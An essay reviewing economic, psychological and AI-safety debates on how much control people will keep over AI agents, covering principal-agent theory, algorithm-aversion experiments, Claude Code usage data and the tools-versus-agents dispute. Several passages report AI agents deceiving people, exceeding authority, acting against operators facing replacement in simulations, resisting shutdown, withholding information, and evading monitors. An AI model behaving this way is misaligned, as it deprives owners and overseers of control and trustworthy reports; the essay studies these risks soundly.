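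Another reader of the exchange objected that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, when Christiano's fear could come true if only a few powerful agents were dangerous. If more capable agents do more good when they succeed and more damage when they fail, the average outcome could improve while the risk of catastrophe rose.

### An act the contract did not foresee

Even a perfectly rational agent in an economic model can take only the actions the economist has specified. In the campaign example it can work or idle, so the worst it can do to the owner is idle, however intelligent it is.

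Suppose the agent takes a third option that the owner has not thought of and buys a stolen list of phone numbers to reach more customers. Usually nobody notices, but there is a 5% chance that fines and lawsuits will cost the owner 2,000, which is an expected loss of 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. She was keeping 60 from the campaign, so on average she is now 40 worse off than if she had hired nobody. Even if the list made the campaign certain to succeed, the expected loss would cancel its whole value of 100, and she would still owe the bonus. If the list does not help the campaign, she comes out ahead only if the chance of fines and lawsuits is below 3%, and she cannot learn from contract theory whether that chance is 5% or 1%.

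The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more extreme example. People ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it does so with a new catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

After reviewing the economic literature on agency in 2020 and consulting economists, Carlier and Davidson thought that it had little bearing on the control of a more capable agent, because the vast majority of models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. They also searched at length for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found two papers. Economists have had little reason to write more because they are usually interested in the opposite case, in which a sophisticated company exploits the mistakes of its customers or workers. Carlier and Davidson added that a small change in the assumptions of an agency model can change its conclusion.

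Hanson maintained that economists had models with perfectly rational agents and less rational principals, and that these did not produce huge extra rents. When a reader asked for examples, he replied with a literature search and three papers. The reader answered that in all three the agent was no more rational than the principal. Such models may still exist, but Hanson's argument relied on them and he did not produce one.

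He had a better reply to the complaint about brittleness, arguing that any theory in any field can be criticized for depending on its assumptions. He also denied calling the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He said he had claimed only that people who think AI is radically different from other agents must argue for that view. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their staff might do, so if this unawareness explained many real failures, economists would have had every reason to model it.

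Carlier and Davidson doubted that new models of this kind would teach anyone much, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the principal has overlooked something terrible. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. The campaign example supports both views. The owner can use it to work out how low the chance of disaster has to be before she should delegate, but she needs evidence about the agent to estimate the chance itself. Hanson's point about the burden of argument settles who should supply that evidence, but it gives no reason to think that the chance is low.

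Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he did not think so. His AI systems could earn ordinary rents, build up influence over time and use it against people later. Similarly, an employee who saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer need not have earned more than anyone else. If that is what Christiano meant, Hanson's observation that rents are usually modest is not an objection to it, although Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading reasonable given Christiano's wording. They also reported an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel to the worry about measurement. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more such measures and pursued them harder, and life has kept improving. This is probably the best evidence against the first half of Christiano's story, though it comes from a period when people rather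 than machines chose and corrected the measures.

### What fills the gaps in a contract

In January 2019, before Christiano and Hanson posted their essays, the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield examined why agents so seldom do the terrible things that their contracts fail to mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to check whether something happened. People who design the reward that an AI system learns from face the same obstacles, so they too will leave gaps.

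Their example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it is later used in a room with a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk round the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply the terms that the contract left out, and those terms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured patients, breaking the vase may be acceptable, unless it is sacred.

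If Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right, experience with human agents is less reassuring about AI than Hanson thought. People who work for others have a sense of what their community will punish, and they care about it even when nobody is watching. Their employers' losses may be modest largely because of this, and an AI system does not automatically share it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and treat that as a reason not to act, much as a person feels guilt. They thought outside penalties would be hard to apply to AI.

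Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are much more likely than the box-carrying robot to know that people dislike broken vases. They may still give that knowledge too little weight when it gets in the way of a task.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also drew advice from research on contracts with gaps. When an agent has several duties and the principal can measure only some of them, she may do better to weaken the rewards for those she can measure. The shop owner who worries about stolen phone numbers could stop rewarding the agent for the campaign's success, so that it has no reason to break the law. The owner would still get the 40 that an idle agent brings in, giving up 20 to avoid an expected loss of 100.

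Another result suggests that supervision can weaken an agent's incentive to gather information. In a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole, this happens when the principal has the right to overrule the agent and knows enough to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that a strategic AI might similarly share less with the people overseeing it, though they cautioned that nobody knows how such systems will develop. The people who approve the AI's decisions would then depend on information from a system that may do better by withholding it.

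### Rewarding and punishing a program

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of governing agents will work on AI, pointing out that rewards and penalties assume an agent with interests of its own. An AI system does not by default care about money or freedom, so a bonus may not improve its work and a fine cannot deter it. Developers could perhaps make it care about its own wealth, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve.

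An agent that does not mind working also earns no rent for its effort. If the agent in the campaign did not mind the effort, the owner would need to pay only a token bonus and could keep nearly the whole 80. In this respect AI agents may be easier to employ than people. But Kolt thinks that they often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer-service program gives the wrong answer to an unfamiliar question, and a bonus does not make an agent more competent.

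Owners can also dismiss an agent, but Kolt notes that shutting down an AI system may be very expensive if important work depends on it, and that some systems may resist. If a bank replaced its loan officers with an AI system and then shut it down, it would have to stop lending until it found a replacement, which might be another copy of the same model.

That leaves owners with supervision and with limits on what a system is able to do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply principal-agent theory to systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others. They describe three reasons the agent in charge can lack knowledge of what the others are doing: they read material it never sees, their decisions depend on millions of internal values that nobody can readily interpret, and they may reveal only part of their reasoning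 or none. When the agents' goals also differ, the system's results fall short of what the principal wanted.

Their remedies come from *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. Some rules change what each party earns, and others restrict what anyone can do. Restrictions suit software better, since an owner can withhold the password to the bank account. But Carlier and Davidson had already noticed that the economists who study such restrictions assume that they hold. When an AI system may be cleverer than the people who designed its restrictions, its owner most needs to know whether those restrictions will hold.

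Some experiments bear on Hanson's claim that smarter agents are no more troublesome. Phelps and Ranson reported in a comment on Overcoming Bias that agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they were working for in a simple online shopping task. The less capable GPT-3.5 adapted more to differences in who knew what, while GPT-4 held more rigidly to its earlier training, so greater capability did not simply mean more trouble. Kolt cites a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which the stated goal was a flawed version of the real one. More capable agents often did better on the stated goal and worse on the real one than less capable agents did. Christiano predicted this pattern, and it counts against Hanson's claim, at least when people state the goal wrongly.

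There is less support so far for Christiano's other fear. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, it knew of no agents that had taken such drastic steps to gain long-term power. Rauba and colleagues cite cases in which models that learned they were about to be replaced acted against the people they worked for, but these occurred in simulations. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to behave well while they were weak, so the lack of real cases does not refute him, but that expectation also makes it harder to say what evidence would.

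Owners of AI agents have one advantage over employers of people, because they can often read an agent's reasoning as it works. METR found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The monitoring systems that companies used caught a lot of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and agents or users could disable or fool them. Rauba and colleagues warn that future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numerical values instead of words. People would then lose this advantage and have to judge the agent by its results, as the shop owner does.

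## Will people give up performance to keep control?

An owner who cannot judge an AI system's work can still refuse to hand the work over. Some critics expected many owners to refuse, even if it left them worse off, because people like to be in charge. They argued that products that act without asking would put buyers off, so companies would have to sell AI systems that people can steer, stop and overrule. On this view, customer demand would keep AI under human control without courts or regulators.

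Suppose a bank is choosing between two lending programs. One decides every application by itself and would add $1m a year to the bank's profits. The other leaves the final decision to a loan officer and would add $900,000. The second will sell better only if most banks think the officer's final say is worth more than $100,000 a year. The argument that the wish for control will limit AI autonomy therefore depends on how much performance people will give up for control, which economists and psychologists measured in the 2010s, mostly without AI risk in mind. It also depends on what kind of control satisfies people, because if buyers are happy with a setting that changes almost nothing, companies will sell them that.

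### Paying to decide for oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on themselves or on a stranger. Each participant, usually a University of Delaware student, was going to take a quiz of ten logic questions and had an anonymous partner with a different quiz. In the main version of the experiment, participants looked at every question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. They then chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if they later answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly.

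Owens and colleagues collected these estimates because most people overrate themselves. A participant may bet on herself because she thinks she is better at quizzes, not because she wants control. The researchers knew which bet each person thought more likely to pay, so they could tell the two motives apart. Given their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

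People seem to give up less for control when they can see how much they are giving up. A 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues gave fuller results for 108 participants. The 86 who saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, when their estimates favoured it 56.3% of the time. The other 22, who never stated any estimates and chose after looking at the two questions, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The difference between the groups could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. A bank that compares two lending programs usually has the figures in front of it, as the 86 did.

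Participants also gave up control when keeping it lowered their chance of winning too much. When the two bets' estimated chances of winning were within ten percentage points of each other, participants chose themselves 65.8% of the time, against 53.8% if they had followed their estimates. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. Owens and colleagues calculated how much chance of winning each person would give up before switching to the partner. The average was between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on the method.

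That average hides large differences between people. By the stricter of the two methods, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule accepted no handicap to have control. Another 18 accepted a handicap averaging about 15 points, and the remaining 6 gave up money to avoid having control. If buyers of AI were like these students, roughly a quarter would pay a lot for a system they could steer, enough to support a business, but most would buy whatever worked best.

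The partner in this experiment was another student of about the same ability. An AI system that does a job far better than its owner corresponds to the cases where almost everyone gave up control.

Participants might also have avoided betting on their partners because they knew so little about them. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave 26 people much more information, including the partner's score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. In this group, the gap between what people chose and what their estimates favoured almost disappeared. But much of this change came from a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners against their own estimates, and the handicap that the average person accepted did not shrink. Owens and colleagues concluded that the wish for control is separate from a dislike of the unknown, but the sample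 was too small to give strong support to either view. The question matters for AI because a company selling it would offer nervous customers a long track record.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a setting closer to a firm, in which one person could make a decision herself or delegate it to someone else. They first found the terms on which she was indifferent between the two. They then offered her the chances and payoffs of each option as a plain lottery, with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money should value the two lotteries equally, but the large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

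People may value control for a reason that gives the objection little support. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control, and only self-reliance explained it. A loan officer who signs off on a program's decisions has a kind of power over the program, but she is no longer relying on herself. If people want self-reliance, human sign-off is a poor way to provide it. They may also feel self-reliant while using a machine that does nearly everything, as many people do with a calculator, and then they lose nothing they care about by delegating to it.

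### Dropping a better forecaster

Psychologists found a seemingly stronger obstacle to delegation in algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this tendency in five studies with more than 2,300 participants.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read the application data of real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In the first stage, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results, a second made its own predictions and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether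 their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and almost twice as large in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, the effect was still statistically clear among people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster.

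Participants lost much more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's record rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had. Seeing their own record lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

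In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own, so participants who bet on themselves gave up about 22%. In the airline task the loss was about 40%. Both losses are larger than the 8% to 15% that the students in Delaware gave up, but those students had estimated their chances numerically. The people who rejected the model may not have realised how much money they were giving up.

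Algorithm aversion also differs from wanting control. In the last of the five studies, participants chose between the model's predictions and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. They had no control either way, yet seeing the model err still made them more likely to choose the stranger. More of them chose the model than in the first study, where the alternative was their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues, cautious about comparing separate experiments, suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. If so, a bank's loan officers would resist the program more than the directors who buy it.

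A more basic problem with relying on algorithm aversion to limit AI autonomy is that it starts when people see a mistake. Most participants who had not seen the model's record chose the model. A lender that adopts a new program may see no bad loans for a year or two, and by then it may no longer have the staff who could do the work instead. Aversion would do the most to slow systems that make frequent, visible, harmless errors and the least to slow those that work well for years and then fail badly, which is the case that worries people who write about AI risk.

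### The power to change a little

The same researchers then looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they were told missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could only use the model's forecasts unchanged. Others could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles, or overrule half of them completely. A later study gave 816 people recruited online the same task and varied how far they could adjust each forecast.

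| Study | What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Change nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Laboratory | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | Change nothing | 47% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

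Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles gave them little control, since the forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. It still raised the share of people who chose the model by about 20 percentage points, almost as much as letting them adjust by up to ten percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues did not detect any effect of the size of the limit on this choice, though they could not rule out a slight one. On average, participants who could adjust by ten percentiles moved the forecasts by only five, and those who could adjust by two moved them by 1.3.

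People who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast better than those who could not, because more of them used the model. In another online study, in which 1,040 people did the airline task, those who could overrule ten forecasts chose the model just as often as those who could make only small adjustments. But they made such large changes that they did no better than people who could change nothing. A company that sells forecasting software, and wants its customers both to buy it and to get good results, should therefore let them make only small adjustments.

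In a final study, participants made a round of forecasts under rules that the researchers set, and then chose a method for the next round. Those who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model, and were more likely to choose an algorithm again. This is a problem for the view that the wish for control will limit delegation, because having a little control made people more willing to delegate later.

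Suppose a bank's loan officers distrust a new program that scores each applicant out of 100, and the bank lets them raise or lower any score by up to two points. If the officers are like the people in these experiments, most will now accept the program, even though they can change the outcome only for applicants within two points of the cut-off. To an outside observer, humans would appear to adjust the scores and make the final decision, but the program would decide nearly every application.

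A critic could reply that safety may require only a small amount of control. The power to switch a system off makes no difference on most days but matters enormously when something goes wrong. The experiments did not test such emergencies. They measured how far people moved ordinary forecasts, for a bonus of a few dollars and with no harm to anyone else, and people might care much more about control over their own medical treatment. This reply is fair, and it helps the objection in one respect, since a company could satisfy the wish for control and still leave its system very capable. But the participants were as content when they could move forecasts by two percentiles as when they could move them by ten. If buyers are like them, a company gains little by offering control that would work in an emergency instead of the kind that is cheapest to build. Buyers' wishes will lead companies to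 offer some control, but whether it is useful will depend on other pressures, such as liability.

The wish to adjust may also fade as systems improve. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people preferred to be able to modify a forecast even when it came from an earlier participant rather than a model. They thought this was because participants expected any forecaster, human or statistical, to make mistakes. If so, people want to adjust forecasts in order to correct errors, and they would have less reason to want that control over a system they believed was nearly always right.

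### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments found people eager to take a machine's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts. Participants wrote down a first guess, received advice and revised their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured how far each person moved toward the advice, so someone who guessed 70 kg, heard 80 kg and settled on 74 kg had moved 40% of the way. People generally moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

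Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also gave its advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than the titles suggest. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and they could take as much or as little of its advice as they liked. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that most people chose the model if they had not seen it err, and that most accepted an imperfect one if they could adjust it. Together, the experiments suggest that people readily rely on an algorithm unless they have seen it fail and have no say in the result. By this account, loan officers would accept a program that recommends decisions and lets them change the result.

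In their 2025 meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues statistically combined the results of 163 studies. They concluded that people prefer AI to a human when they believe the AI is more capable and do not think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human. People might welcome an algorithm that spots fraudulent payments and still want a person to conduct their therapy.

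Of the two conditions, belief in AI's ability will probably spread as the systems get better, so reluctance that comes from doubting it should be temporary. The wish for someone to consider one's own case might last, and it is the critics' strongest argument in medicine, counselling and perhaps hiring. But it is mostly a wish of patients and applicants. It does little to stop a company from handing its purchasing, logistics or software over to AI, because the people affected by that work don't expect personal attention.

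### What workers want and what users do

Most of these experiments used simple statistical models, and people made their choices within an hour. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) provides some evidence on AI agents. Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks in their jobs. The workers said whether they would like an AI agent to take over each task, and how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-step scale from no involvement to essential involvement.

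Workers favoured automating about 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. An equal partnership between worker and agent, the middle step on the scale of involvement, was the most common preference in about 45% of the occupations. Both results fit the objection fairly well, because people are willing to delegate but many want to stay involved in what they delegate.

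The survey, though, recorded the wishes of people who will often have no say. An accountant may want an equal partnership with an agent, but her employer decides which software to buy and how many accountants to keep. Employers also have competitors, which the students in the laboratory did not. In an invented example, a firm has sales of $100m and costs of $92m, for a profit of $8m. If keeping people in charge raises its costs by 10%, the firm loses $1.2m a year, while an otherwise identical rival that delegates still earns $8m. A preference that costs a student less than a dollar or two can therefore be too expensive for a firm. Senior managers may well be more reluctant to give up their own authority than their staff's.

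*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) uses Anthropic's own records of its agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user for permission before steps such as running a command or changing a file, but users can let it approve everything automatically. New users did this in roughly 20% of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did it in over 40%.

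Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Military planners call this moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The interruptions are good evidence that many of these users are paying attention, and they count against the idea that people stop caring once they trust the agent.

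Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people believe that users supervise it well, and nobody outside the company can check the records. The figures may also compare different sorts of people, because someone who reaches 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, and those who distrusted it probably gave up long before. So the rise from 20% to 40% may overstate how much any one person's habits change. Even so, the people who know the agent best, who must all have seen it make mistakes, are the most willing to let it act alone, which is the opposite of what we would expect from algorithm aversion.

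In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. It was introducing a mode in which another AI system judges which actions are safe, and the agent asks the user much less often. That rate could mean that the agent was nearly always right, or that users agreed out of habit, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who work like this still want control and believe they still have it.

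Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to how much control customers have. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. In another study, people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily. A company that uses such ratings to improve its product will learn to make people feel in charge, whether or not they are.

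Programmers are also an easy case for delegation. They usually keep earlier versions of their files, so a mistake they notice soon is easy to undo, and they're better placed than most people to notice it. Payments and letters are harder to take back, so people who let an agent send them may go on approving each one for longer. The survey and the company's records therefore don't directly conflict. Workers described how they would like to share many kinds of work with AI, while the records cover only one kind, in which sharing control was tedious and giving it up was fairly safe.

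The critics were partly right about Claude Code. Anthropic supplied a product that people can steer and that asks permission by default, but it also included a setting that turns these requests off, because customers wanted that too.

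## Has useful AI turned out to need autonomous agents?

Users who switch off Claude Code's permission requests want an agent that works without stopping to ask for approval. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had called the practical incentives for building agents "surprisingly weak". He reasoned that people value AI systems for the tasks they perform, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that a large collection of bounded services could perform all of them.

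But the agent he meant was a single general system that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world. He counted an agent with a fixed, limited job as another service. That makes his forecast harder to test, because the agents that companies sell in 2026 fall between a translation program and the system he had in mind. His critics argued that competition would keep pushing companies towards that system.

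### Removing the slowest step

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had argued for agents three years earlier in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. The proposal relied on the idea that software works in two steps. A program first calculates which action would best serve some aim, then either shows the result to the user, as a map application shows a route, or carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep the two steps separate.

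Branwen replied that buyers want the action itself. Someone who opens a map application wants to be at the destination, and good advice about the route is a substitute. He also argued from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the time the other steps take. In his example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast the algorithm becomes.

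Suppose a programmer takes nine hours to write a code change and a colleague takes one hour to review it.

| Who writes the change | Writing | Review | Time saved by dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% |
| An AI ten times as fast | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 53% |
| An AI a hundred times as fast | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 92% |

The reviewer does the same work in every row, but as the AI improves, a firm gains more by removing her. This is also why a firm might replace her with an AI that reviews less well, as long as it is much faster.

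The human role has shrunk in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders, but players later left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes only by clicking on the wrong square. But people are unusually easy to remove from chess, because every game ends with a clear result and a bad move hurts nobody else. A bank that drops its loan officers may not learn for years whether they were improving its lending decisions.

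Branwen allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would always remain. The rule requiring two pilots in the cockpit fits this description, since manufacturers keep pushing to relax it and regulators have so far refused.

Drexler answered the argument about speed by distinguishing people who take part in the work from people who guide or monitor it, and argued that the second group can act outside the fast part of the process. He saw little need for human intervention in basic AI research because it doesn't affect the outside world directly. In applications, he considered finding out what people want to be part of the service rather than a delay. This answers the argument about speed, but his approach removes human sign-off on each step of research, so people rely on monitoring to notice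 when something goes wrong.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. If an owner asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, that plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources. This argument is weaker than Branwen's because the owner can still refuse, though she would be refusing the plan she asked for.

### Choosing what to learn

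Branwen also claimed that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to learn from learns faster. He cites a toy problem from research on this. In a simple version, a program must find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point lies above or below it. If the points arrive at random, the program needs roughly 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose each point, it needs about ten, because it can always test the middle of the remaining range. In general, choosing the points reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

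He found the same advantage at every level of AI development. A network does better if it can focus on the important parts of its input or spend longer on hard questions. Developers get better results when algorithms choose the training examples and design the network. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself and trying positions that had never appeared in human games.

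Branwen also offered what he called a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. Sometimes acting will help, and then the agent can do better. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He admitted that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train.

Much of this evidence concerns choices that have little to do with autonomy. A translation program that concentrates on certain words in a sentence makes a choice in Branwen's sense, but it decides nothing that a person would otherwise have approved. Drexler drew a similar distinction between reinforcement learning, which improves a system by rewarding successful attempts, and the product it is used to make, which need not be an agent. Researchers had used it to design networks that recognise images, for example. Even when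 the product is an agent, it need not learn while it works. Self-driving cars send driving data to the manufacturer, which trains a new version, tests it and distributes it. A thousand cars gather data a thousand times as fast as one, and no car has to experiment on the road.

Language models have since provided a test of Branwen's and Drexler's views. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by predicting text from a huge fixed collection, without choosing its examples or acting in any environment. By Branwen's account that is how a tool learns, and it produced an enormous advance. In *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2019, Scott Alexander had wondered how services could handle problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such problems need broad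 knowledge but denied that only an agent could have it. The record of GPT-3 and its successors supports him, since they picked up a good deal of broad knowledge from text.

Yet the same models, which gained their knowledge through tool-like learning, are easy to turn into agents. Branwen added a note to his essay saying he had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour in tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Developers have since also used reinforcement learning to train models to solve long problems and use other software.

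### Work that is hard to divide

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the services model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) on his blog, Thinking Complete. He expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly all of them. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

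He began with tasks that are hard to divide among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. People also use largely the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services turned out to need similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient. And something would have to choose and combine services for each new job. This "overseer" would need wide knowledge of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods, which makes it look a lot like the agent that the services were supposed to replace.

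Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they disagreed only about how well such a composite would perform. Drexler argues in his report that composites perform better. A car that learned only from driving would seldom see a child run after a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so it would do better to draw on a separate component that had learned about people from many settings. He also found it implausible that the best way to make a system both drive skilfully and converse wittily was to train it as an undivided whole.

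Alexander thought an agent would be more effective than a program whose plans a human had to read and carry out, so there would eventually be pressure to build one. He wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. They disagreed less than it seemed, because Drexler also expected somebody to build a general, self-improving agent unless others actively prevented it. He thought the motive would be curiosity and a long-standing dream rather than profit, and he hoped that by then people would have powerful services to help them contain the agent.

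### How large a service has to be

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, posted in February 2019, Hanson restated the dispute as one about the size of tasks. If the work of an economy divides efficiently into many small tasks, narrow services can do them, and none would need to take over the world. If the work comes in large pieces that can't be divided without great loss, a few systems will do most of it, and people should worry about those systems' goals.

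He collected several arguments for big lumps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the history of machine learning, including computer vision and language, showed that systems trained as a whole beat those that engineers assemble from designed parts. He expected services to arrive first and a single agent to outperform them later. The writer Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people check each subtask before the services proceed. He thought the checks might delay the cure by hours or by months compared with an agent working alone. He had no realistic example in which the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer the agent, but found the cancer project close enough to be unsettling.

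Hanson replied by pointing to the history of firms. Marx and Engels predicted that a few giant companies would come to run everything, and many people found this plausible. But companies do for themselves the things that need close coordination or are hard to specify in a contract, and they buy the rest, so most scholars do not expect even unregulated firms to grow without limit. Hanson thought people who worried about AI were repeating the old mistake. Even the best machine-learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure, and he expected larger ones to need more.

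The evidence since then differs between models and products. Models have become very lumpy, in that a single language model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract. Alexander's illustration of Drexler's idea, in which a service for running presidential campaigns could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet, no longer fits. Shah was right about this. The analogy with firms may have misled Hanson here, because a company that enters another line of business has to hire and manage more people, whereas a model that can do one more task costs little more to copy.

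AI products, however, still consist of parts. A typical agent is a language model that an ordinary program calls in a loop. The program sends the model the user's goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with text, which may be a request to run a test or open a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model reports that it has finished. Each call is a bounded task of the sort that Drexler described. The model usually learns nothing from a call, and the goal persists only because the program sends it again each time.

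Companies also use the word "agent" for many products that are not very autonomous. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) sorted products marketed as AI agents by their advertised capabilities, placing some in several categories. Of 286 entries, 198 were for finding, analysing or recommending information, with Netflix among the examples, and only 54 were for automating work or carrying out commands. Some of the products may not be agents at all. The count predates the agents of 2026, but it is a reason not to treat sales of "agents" as proof that customers want autonomy.

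Some engineers now want to put agents back inside services. *Agentic Services Computing* (2025) argues that developers have to set explicit boundaries on autonomous behaviour before anyone can reuse, monitor or audit it. Under that design, the customer buys a defined piece of work, such as diagnosing a fault in a data centre, and an agent decides how to do it. Drexler's model allows this. The design shows that companies can combine agents with clear limits, though it leaves open how wide they will make those limits.

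### What companies hand to agents in 2026

Companies that make AI agents use them heavily themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported how much of the company's new code its AI model Claude had written. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, gave figures for large firms in general.

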